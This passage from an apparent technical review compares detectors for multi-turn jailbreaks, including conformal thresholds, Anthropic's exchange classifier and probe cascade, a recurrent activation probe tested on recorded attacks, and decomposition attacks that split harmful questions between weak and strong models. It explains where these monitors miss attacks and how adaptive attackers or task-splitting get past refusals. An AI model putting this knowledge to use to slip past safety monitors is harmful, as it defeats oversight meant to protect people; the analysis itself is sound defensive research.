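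The choice of threshold was also a problem on ordinary traffic. The modified CRA-Net flagged all 1,000 conversations in a sample of everyday chat at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher threshold and report that it caught every attack in their synthetic test. But they chose it using the same 1,000 conversations, and a small shift in the scores could bring all the false alarms back. They also list 90% recall at the lower threshold. A lower threshold can't catch fewer attacks in the same test, so the 90% is probably the target they set during calibration.

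On the original eight-turn test, CRA-Net raised its alarms an average of 1.83 turns before the end. The modified version raised them 3.65 turns before the end, but it flagged 29.2% of harmless conversations, versus 0.8% for the basic version. Elsewhere, the paper defines detection time relative to the start of the harmful pattern rather than the end of the conversation, so it is unclear how much harm the earlier alarms would prevent. The refusal trend is slow by design because it needs about six turns after refusals begin to fall.

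### Comparing the turns with one another

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate summary of each turn instead of compressing everything into one memory. A language model with 278 million parameters encodes up to 256 tokens of each user or model turn into a summary of 768 numbers. The detector keeps these summaries for the 24 most recent turns.

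When a turn arrives, the detector encodes it, adds a summary of it to a list, and drops the oldest summary if the list is full. A four-layer transformer reads the list. It can compare any two turns, such as an early refusal and a later version of the same request, and it can look back at the individual tokens in a turn. This takes much less computation than comparing every token in the conversation with every other token.

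Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 contained attacks. Both sets mix public and synthetic conversations. The harmless conversations include hard negatives, which grow longer and more complex as attacks do.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
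| Same encoder, with turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B reading the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Hu and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.9394. They report 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest competitor, although its recall and precision give 0.840. The comparison favours their detector because it was trained on nearly 100,000 labelled examples, some from the same public collections as the test, while Claude is a general-purpose model. They did remove test conversations that shared opening or closing passages with the training set. All of them work for Zscaler, which sells security software.

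The averaged version is a more informative comparison because it uses the same type of encoder and the same turns, but can't give some turns more weight or compare one turn with another. Its recall was 16.5 points lower and its false-positive rate was higher. This is good evidence that using the relationships between turns helps a monitor, at least on this mixture of conversations.

Letting the detector look back at individual tokens mainly reduced false alarms. Without this ability, recall fell only to 90.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. Hu and colleagues found that this version tended to flag harmless instructional conversations, which also become more detailed as they go on.

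They define a detection time, the first turn at which the score crosses the threshold, but report no detection times. The published results come from a single judgment near the end of each conversation, when everything except the model's last reply is available. A live monitor would have to judge the conversation after every user message, with less evidence and more chances of a false alarm.

### A guarantee about missed attacks

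An operator still has to choose a threshold for any of these detectors. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples, to limit the share of attacks that succeed. The guarantees described earlier for sequential monitors instead limit false alarms on harmless conversations.

Conf-Guard can use any score that updates during a conversation. Its state is the latest score. Low scores are suspicious, so the conversation ends the first time the score is at or below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues combine a guard model's score with a measure of how unusual the newest turn is. They calculate this measure as the average distance between the turn's embedding and those of the five most similar turns in a harmless collection.

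To set the threshold, an operator collects attack conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each. For each attack, the operator finds the lowest threshold that would have ended the conversation before the user saw that reply. If there are 60 attacks and the goal is to stop at least 90% of future ones, the operator sorts the 60 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 55th.

If the next attack comes from the same source as the first 60, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 61 positions among theirs. Only 6 of those positions are above the 55th threshold, so the attack's chance of succeeding is at most 6/61, or 9.8%. This bound holds however poor the score is and whatever the distribution of attacks.

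If the score doesn't separate attacks from harmless conversations well, the method meets its target by ending many harmless conversations. Too few example attacks have the same effect. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, even stopping all 15 isn't enough to support the guarantee, so the method would stop every conversation before it started. A 95% target requires at least 19 attacks, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

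In most of the tests, one language model played the attacker, using 13 strategies across 10 topics, and another played the target. The target model labelled its own replies as harmful or harmless, and the process relied on those labels apart from a manual check by the researchers. The researchers also replayed attacks from a human-written collection. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when each detector wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations. In the compliant condition, the target model had instructions to put compliance ahead of safety.

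| Attacker | Compliant model: Conf-Guard | Compliant model: best single classifier | Normal model: Conf-Guard | Normal model: best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| People | 47.2% | 56.2% | 19.8% | 31.4% |

On the synthetic attacks, Conf-Guard was at most two points better than the best existing classifier, and on one set it was slightly worse. It helped more with attacks written by people, but nearly half of those still succeeded against the compliant model. An operator who wanted to stop 90% of them would have to accept many more false alarms. The gap between human and synthetic attacks suggests that testing only on synthetic conversations can overstate how well a monitor works.

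Most of the guard models in this comparison judged only the newest turn. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history. Against the compliant Gemini model, 47.6% of attacks succeeded when the guard read one turn at a time, and 73.1% succeeded when it also read the history. The history made almost no difference on the human-written attacks.

Conf-Guard measures timing by whether the conversation ended before the first harmful reply reached the user, and doesn't report an average number of turns. In its main setting, the target model must finish each reply before the monitor decides whether to show it. In another setting, the monitor judges the user's message before the model answers, which saves computing. Here, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the monitor let the model answer a malicious message, whether or not the reply was harmful.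 By that measure, and at the same false-alarm rate, 58.4% of the human-written attacks succeeded against the compliant model and 61.6% against the normal one. The rates for synthetic attacks stayed within two points of those in the table.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if the calibration attacks and the new attack were shuffled together, their order would carry no information about which was new. Turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so the assumption allows an attacker to change tactics in response to the model's answers. A provider could roughly satisfy the assumption by hiring attackers at random from a fixed group and using some of their conversations for calibration and the rest for testing.

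An attacker who finds that the monitor stops one approach can try another, and people share the approaches that work. Over time, the attacks it misses become a larger share of those it faces. A threshold that stops 95% of the original mixture of attacks could stop none from a person who has learned to use only the remaining 5%. The 95% figure would still be correct for the original mixture, but attackers would no longer be using that mixture.

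Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by calibrating a monitor on some attack strategies and testing it on others. The attack success rate stayed within the guaranteed limit in most cases but not all. The attackers didn't study the monitor's decisions, so the test doesn't show whether the limit would hold against attackers who did. Recalibrating on recent attacks would help, but only after the provider had found and labelled them.

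Because the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, repeated attempts are a problem even if the attacks never change. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who started 14 conversations would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

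## Does judging each reply in its full context help?

The model's reply often clarifies an ambiguous user message. For example, the answer to "yes, go on" will contain either the bread recipe or the weapon instructions. But a reply can be a fragment too. If the model explains how to prepare "the second ingredient" without naming it, a monitor needs the earlier conversation to identify it. An exchange classifier has that context because it judges the reply and the earlier conversation together.

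Extra context can also mislead a monitor. Lek and colleagues found that several guard models flagged safe replies because the prompt was unsafe. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 stopped fewer attacks when it read the history. Whether context helps therefore depends largely on how developers train the monitor to use it.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a weakness in each in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The prompt classifier missed harmful requests that attackers had scattered in pieces through a longer, harmless-looking text. The reply classifier, which didn't receive the prompt, missed replies whose harmful meaning was clear only from the prompt. Only the reply classifier lacked context, since the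 prompt classifier received the whole request.

Attacks of this kind tend to make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The loss varied a lot, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier replaces both. It reads the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, using all the preceding text each time. It stores its computations on earlier text, so it doesn't reread the conversation for each batch. Cunningham and colleagues hoped that a scattered request would become easier to recognise once the model started assembling the pieces in its reply.

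They built the classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small language model, and trained it to judge prompts. It also worked on exchanges without special training. It needed about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers, because the old reply classifier was a smaller model. Any improvement could therefore come from using a larger model on the replies, from showing it the prompt, or from both.

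### Making it cheap enough to run

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier before the main one. It screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones. A false alarm at this stage wastes some computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the threshold can be loose enough to pass on about 10% of traffic.

The small classifier costs about a third as much as the main one. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

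1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total because it runs on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 in that reduction came from a newer, more efficient main classifier.

Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. In an earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues had found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the protected model's size, while adding almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Because the probe itself uses so little compute, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

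When the probe passes on an exchange, the system combines both scores, expressed as log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

For example, a probe score of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of harm, and a classifier score of −3 to a 5% chance. Their combined score is −0.25, or a 44% chance. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but it has no effect on an exchange that the probe doesn't send to it.

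The system keeps the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-sized classifier let through fewer attacks than combining two text classifiers. The system also needs the text classifier because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

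Other developers have adopted similar designs. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed cascades that start with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade with a different purpose, catching misbehaviour by the company's own agents. It also starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and further automated investigation before people respond.

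### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic tested each version by paying outsiders to attack it. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The largest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

Language models graded the answers against a list of key details for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

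| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Per 100,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's rate was about half that of the separate classifiers, but it is based on only two discovered vulnerabilities. If both systems had been equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. For the cascade with a probe, the figure is about 15%. Pooling all three exchange-based systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. A gap that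 large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. These calculations treat each discovery as independent, which may overstate the evidence if participants borrowed from one another.

The campaigns also differed in ways that could bias the result in either direction. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading lists, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. The systems protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues think the model matters less than the classifiers.

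The universal jailbreaks show the same pattern. Participants found four attacks that got the model behind the separate classifiers to answer all eight questions at half the undefended level of detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none for either cascade. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the cascade with a probe revealed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

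People send many queries while developing one attack, so vulnerabilities per query are not a false-negative rate. The figures are useful for comparing systems that faced similar attackers, but they don't measure what share of harmful exchanges each system catches.

The refusal rates come from real traffic. Anthropic measured the final system's rate between December 2025 and January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a monitor scores queries without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the original 2025 system, an almost eightfold difference, but their own version of the separate classifiers refused only 0.073%. The two exchange-based systems without a probe refused less than the final one, so the probe mainly helped by reducing compute. The rates also include correct refusals, so the false-positive rate must be slightly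 lower.

### Judging an unfinished reply

A monitor that can stop a reply before the user sees it has to score the reply while the model is still writing it. An unfinished reply is an unusual fragment because the missing evidence doesn't exist yet.

This complicates training because Anthropic's labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless safety advice, then one gives dangerous instructions. If training penalises errors equally at every token, the probe does best by giving the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. On live traffic, it would then score every reply that starts with safety advice as possibly harmful.

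Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. If zₜ is the probe's log-odds score at token t, the weight of that token is

weight = exp(zₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z ÷ τ)

The sum runs over the tokens of the exchange. The setting τ, which they fixed at 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

An invented four-token reply shows the effect. The probe scores the first three tokens at −3 (probably harmless) and the last at +3 (probably harmful). The table gives the loss, which is the penalty that training is designed to reduce.

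| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 3.03 |

Low scores on the opening of a harmful exchange add almost nothing to the probe's loss, but a single false alarm in a harmless exchange accounts for nearly all of that exchange's loss. This suits a live monitor, because one alarm stops everything after it, while a low early score does no damage if a high one follows in time.

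Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't count as evidence of harm. On live traffic, the probe uses a moving average, which takes less memory. Weighting and averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks on the earlier exchanges, and using both worked best. Averaging over many more than 16 tokens made the probe worse.

In any exchange of at least 16 tokens, the training loss excludes the first 15 positions, so the probe is never trained directly on them. These positions usually hold the chat template or the start of the prompt, so the loss would still include a one-word reply late in a conversation.

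The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in this test. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point during the reply, even if some harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate.

### A memory that updates at every token

Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI took a different approach to the same training problem. They trained their Iris Cyber Probe on labels for small pieces of a conversation, so it didn't have to infer which part of a session made it harmful.

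A language model divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, it then worked through a series of questions about the company's cybersecurity policy, using the conversation up to that point. When it was unsure of an answer, it explored both possibilities, and a chunk received a label only if every path led to the same verdict. Because one chunk can contain both the monitored model's reasoning and the harmful command that follows, an alarm during the reasoning counts as a correct detection. If only the command had been labeled, that alarm would have counted as an error.

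The training set had about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and 22% of the chunks were harmful. Just over half of the conversations came from real use of deployed systems. Another third came from an automated attacker that pursued harmful goals against a target agent, and outside vendors supplied the rest.

The Iris probe reads the activations at one layer of Beam, Reflection AI's own model. At each token of the prompt, reasoning, reply and tool results, it condenses 5,120 activation values into 64, then uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, which starts at zero in each conversation. DeepContext's update has the same general form but happens once per user message.

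Its recurrent network, a minGRU, is also simpler, because the current token alone determines how much of the old memory is replaced and what replaces it. Beam's activations at that token already reflect the earlier text, so this is less of a limitation than it might seem.

Alfano and colleagues used different thresholds for requests and the model's own actions, because harmless examples of each tend to get different scores. They raised or lowered both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in the validation set, then repeated this with a limit of 1%.

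The table shows the results on 6,282 test sessions at the looser setting. The last three rows are for language models that read each finished chunk along with the text before it.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Stateless probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
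| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, and the two monitors caught nearly the same share of harmful sessions. At the precise setting, where the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 5.85%, the probe's advantage was mostly that it found more of the harm within a session.

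The stricter setting gives a fairer chunk-level comparison because the Iris probe and GLM-5.3 Flash each flagged about 1.6% of harmless chunks. On this test set, the probe caught 65.0% of the harmful chunks, while GLM caught 36.8%.

The probe had a considerable advantage, however, because the same labelling process, applying the same version of the policy, produced both its training labels and the test labels. It had a million examples of how that process applies the policy, while the language models had only a written policy, one call per chunk and a low reasoning setting. In one session, the user presented the destruction of billing records as routine clean-up. Kimi K3 gave the harmful request a suspicion score of 55 out of 100, below its threshold of 63, and so did not flag it.

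### What the memory adds

The stateless probe is the best comparison for judging the effect of the Iris probe's memory, although the two probes also differ in layer and size. In rescaled AUROC below a 10% false-positive rate, the Iris probe scored 0.884 on chunks and the stateless probe 0.835. On whole sessions, the scores were closer, at 0.950 and 0.939. The model's activations apparently carry most of the context a probe needs to recognise a harmful session, and the memory mainly helps it locate the harm.

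The memory also needed a lot of data to be useful. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent and stateless designs performed about equally well. The recurrent design did better with more chunks, and its results were still improving at a million.

The type of training label affected how well probes located harm more than the choice of design did. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in their labels. One probe had a label for each chunk, and the other had a single label for the whole session. In a typical pair, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on the model's actions, while the probe with session labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. On whole sessions, the probe with session labels scored slightly higher, at 0.958 against 0.947. An operator who only wants to know which sessions to review could therefore use session labels, which are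 cheaper.

An operator who wants to stop harm as it happens needs the alarm to come at the right time. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the Iris probe's first alarm at the looser setting came:

- before the first harmful chunk in 10%
- during that chunk in 56%
- after it in 28%
- never in 6%

So at least one harmful chunk had already passed in more than a quarter of the sessions that count toward the 94% recall. The early alarms are hard to interpret, because some may reflect real warning signs while others may be false alarms that happened to occur in harmful sessions.

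The probe also flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in harmless sessions. One explanation is that an earlier harmful chunk makes the probe more likely to flag the harmless ones that follow, much as an unsafe prompt made some guard models flag safe replies. Another is that some of the labels are wrong. Alfano and colleagues inspected these chunks and found that many appeared to contain harmful content, but they don't give a number.

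Real traffic was harder for the probe than synthetic traffic. At the stricter setting, it caught 92.1% of the harmful synthetic sessions and 72.7% of those from deployment. A probe trained only on synthetic sessions scored 0.698 on chunks from deployment and vendors. Training on a similar number of chunks from all the sources raised this to 0.836 and lowered the score on synthetic sessions by only 0.007. If Reflection AI had trained only on synthetic conversations, the monitor would have been poor, and testing only on them as well would have overstated how well it worked.

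OpenAI has developed a comparable monitor, described in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (2026). Alfano and colleagues say it uses an attention probe with some form of decay and learns from labels on whole turns. They tested a related attention probe, but it used chunk labels and differed in other ways, so its weaker result in the table doesn't show how OpenAI's monitor performs.

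### Replaying recorded attacks

To test whether the Iris probe could catch successful attacks, Alfano and colleagues used recordings from Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had tried to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, adapting its approach to Beam's responses. It succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts (8.27%).

At the looser setting, the probe flagged 1,171 of the successes before the model began its answer and 24 more during the answer. That left 87 unflagged, which would cut the success rate to 0.56%. Without the flags raised during the answer, the rate would be 0.72%.

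Scoring the answer therefore added little in this test, which suggests that the evidence often exists before there is any reply to judge. Some of that evidence may be in Beam's reasoning rather than the user's prompt, because the probe also reads the reasoning Beam produces before it answers. Anthropic intended its exchange classifier for cases where the reply reveals something hidden in the prompt, and Shade's attacks may have included few of those.

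The success rate per attempt also understates the remaining risk. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours, and for 16 of these at least one success still got past the probe. A person who wants one particular harmful result doesn't care how many attempts fail, as long as the provider lets them keep trying.

The replay can't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it. Shade adapted to Beam but received no feedback from the probe, so nothing steered it toward attacks that the probe misses. With feedback, an attacker could concentrate on approaches like the 87 that raised no alarm. As with Conf-Guard's guarantee, the probe's 93% detection rate on recorded successes would then no longer predict its performance.

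Anthropic's red-teamers attacked the working system and could change their approach after each refusal, so their results are stronger evidence about determined attackers, even though they don't include a recall figure. A good test of the Iris probe would be to have Shade attack Beam again with the probe on, then compare the number of behaviours Shade achieves with the original 77.

### Longer sessions

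The Iris probe outperformed the other monitors at every length, but all the monitors became less accurate as more text preceded the chunk they were judging. Alfano and colleagues measured this only on synthetic sessions to rule out a change of data source as the cause, but long and short sessions still differ in content.

The decline could have several causes. A memory of 128 numbers has to discard most of a session of tens of thousands of tokens. But the language models declined too, even though they could read the earlier text directly, so the small memory can't be the whole explanation. Later chunks may depend more on details from far back, which are hard to find in a long transcript. The data may also get worse, because the simulated tools in long synthetic sessions sometimes contradicted earlier events. Only 29 test sessions had chunks with 128,000 or more tokens before them, so the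 result at that length is very imprecise.

The test set also has few long conversations that start innocently and turn harmful, which is the case that matters most for gradual misuse. Only 91 of the sessions from the synthetic campaign and the vendors had their first harmful chunk after more than 8,000 tokens. A monitor could do well on the other sessions and still be poor at connecting a late request with something much earlier in the conversation.

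### How much delay the user sees

Having a separate language model read everything takes a lot of compute in long sessions. Each language model needed about 19 calls per session to score every chunk in the test set, and each call included the earlier conversation. Reusing saved computations reduces the compute needed, but the Iris probe processes each token only once and carries its memory forward.

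Even a small probe delays replies somewhat if the service holds back each token until the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured the delay with 64 people using Beam at once on four graphics processors. When the probe shared one of the processors, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The median time for a complete response rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds.

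Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6% and the complete response time to 3.50 seconds. But the operator pays for five processors to do roughly the work of four, so output per processor falls by about 20%. The 0.6% in the paper's summary therefore reflects the user's experience but understates the operator's costs. At this load, sharing a processor would be much cheaper for anyone who can accept another tenth of a second before the first word.

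These delays depend heavily on how well the probe is integrated into the software that runs the model. The AI company Goodfire described a similar integration for cybersecurity monitors on Kimi K3 in October 2026, but it hasn't released the code, according to Alfano and colleagues. Reflection AI has published instructions for two widely used open-source systems. Anthropic found that this engineering can matter as much as the classifier, because faults in the surrounding software sometimes let harmful exchanges through even when the classifier was working.

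## What do monitors miss when a task is split into separate requests?

When someone spreads a task over separate sessions, a monitor that reads one whole conversation still gets only part of the task. It can catch the task only if that part looks suspicious on its own.

### Combining a strong model with a weak one

Someone who wants help with a harmful task can use two kinds of model. The most capable models have safety training and monitors, and they usually refuse. Models that anyone can download tend to be less capable, but a little extra training removes their refusals. The most capable models therefore refuse some harmful tasks that the downloadable ones can't complete.

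Decomposition splits a task between a weak model and a strong one. As Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt described it in 2024, the weak model divides the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses the answers to finish the job. The company running the strong model sees only those questions. The original task and the final result can stay on the user's own computer.

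Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure what the strong model contributes, which they call misuse uplift:

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone

If the weak model completes 25% of a set of harmful tasks alone and 45% with the strong model's answers, the uplift is 20 percentage points. If it does as well alone as with those answers, the uplift is zero, and even a perfect monitor on the strong model would prevent none of the harm.

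Uplift includes any help from the strong model, whether or not the person splits the task. A model that rarely refuses can therefore provide a lot of uplift by answering harmful questions directly.

### Questions that only a strong model can answer

Many existing tests were unsuitable for measuring uplift. On parts of one standard set of harmful requests, most models scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, so a stronger model could add little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice set that Glukhov and colleagues also used, so an attacker had almost no refusals to get round.

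Brown and colleagues therefore built a new test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which they first posted in June 2025 and later extended to newer models. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, then filtered the 4,800 results:

- 4,042 remained after they kept only questions on which several strong models with few refusals agreed on the answer.
- 1,227 remained after they kept only questions that a safety-trained Claude model refused.
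- 50 biology questions remained after they kept only those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

(The paper's appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, which would make the surviving share even smaller than 1%.)

The filters select questions with a large gap between strong and weak models. This makes uplift easier to measure, but the results don't show how much uplift a typical harmful question would give. Agreement between models also replaces an expert's answer, so a mistake that all the strong models share would count as correct.

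The table shows the percentage of the 50 questions each method answered correctly. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column shows the results after Brown and colleagues trained it to split questions better.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split | Split, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
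| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so some models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Splitting the questions raised GPT-5's score by 44 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by almost 39. These increases measure how well splitting gets around refusals, while the uplift is the gain over the weak model alone, which scored close to 25%. The uplift was about 20 points with GPT-5 and 17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

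Some of that gain may come from the splitting itself. When Qwen2.5-7B divided the questions and also answered the parts itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, so the strong models' answers may have added only about 10 to 15 points. The test also has only 50 questions, which gives a score near 45% a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone.

Jailbreaks did better than the original form of splitting on every model except GPT-5. The trained version of splitting clearly beat jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3, and was slightly ahead on GPT-4o. The comparison slightly favors jailbreaks, because the table gives the best of four for each model. Splitting was most useful against the model that was hardest to jailbreak.

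The models also refused many of the split questions. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. At that rate, a person who sent twelve to GPT-5 would get about six refusals. Those refusals could be good evidence of misuse if the provider could link them to the same person.

### How much the weak model matters

Brown and colleagues repeated the test with much stronger downloadable models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's answers. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's answers, but gained 12 points with Gemini 2.5's. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's answers. However, its score alone was low partly because it refused some questions, and a determined attacker could remove those refusals.

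Qwen3-235B alone therefore did much better than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5's help. As downloadable models improve, the uplift on a fixed set of questions will tend to shrink even as attackers become more capable. A low uplift can mean that the strong model's safeguards work, or that attackers no longer need the strong model.

All seven guarded models have successors, so the scores don't describe current systems. Splitting helped less on 15 questions about cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

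Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of real-world harm here, as it was in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments. The answer options also make a question easier to split, because each one suggests something to look up. Brown and colleagues' results are good evidence that separate answers can help a weak model get past another model's refusals, but much weaker evidence about how much those answers would help a person do harm.

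### Can a monitor recognise one piece?

Brown and colleagues also tested whether Llama Guard 3 could recognise the requests one at a time. They then trained it on a fifth of the requests, which came from the same attacks as the rest. The table gives the AUROC before and after this training.

| | Split requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on the same attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

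Without the extra training, the guard model was only slightly better than guessing on split requests. Training helped with both kinds of attack, but it used labelled examples of the exact attacks the monitor would face, all written by the same model, and a provider rarely has such examples.

These figures are hard to interpret because Brown and colleagues labelled each request by the question it came from, not by its own content. A request was "unsafe" if it came from one of their new questions, which safety-trained models refuse, and "safe" if it came from a WMDP question, which those models answer. A request for the definition of a protein would therefore count as unsafe if it came from a harmful question about a disease, and a monitor that called it harmless would count as wrong.

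So the highest achievable AUROC is probably below 1, perhaps well below. Suppose that a monitor could identify 52% of the unsafe requests with certainty, and that the other 48% were no different from safe ones. Its AUROC would be

0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.76

This matches the trained guard model's score on split requests. The experiment can't show whether a score of 0.76 comes from a mediocre monitor or from an excellent one when nearly half the requests contain no useful evidence.

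The safe requests also make the test harder because they are hard negatives, drawn like the attacks from questions about hazardous biology. Llama Guard 3 would almost certainly separate the attacks more easily from ordinary requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

However, the labels could also make the trained monitor look better than it is. GPT-4.1 rewrote every question behind an unsafe request, while the questions behind the safe ones came from the original collection. If the rewriting left traces in topic or wording, the guard model could learn to recognise those traces instead of harm. A better comparison would use split versions of harmless questions that GPT-4.1 had rewritten in the same style.

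Activation probes may also miss split requests. Brown and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 3 8B for different kinds of request. Jailbreaks appeared near questions that models refuse, while most split requests appeared near questions that models answer, and more so when the question was split into more parts. The plot reduces thousands of activation values to two dimensions, so a probe might find a difference that the plot doesn't show.

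In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test with more closely matched harmless requests. They divided 91 harmful tasks into 365 pieces of functionality, then collected 11,393 requests in which other users wanted the same pieces for harmless reasons. The collection doesn't show how often attackers and harmless users request each piece on a real service, so it can't show how strongly a request for that piece suggests misuse.

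### Splitting a task for an agent

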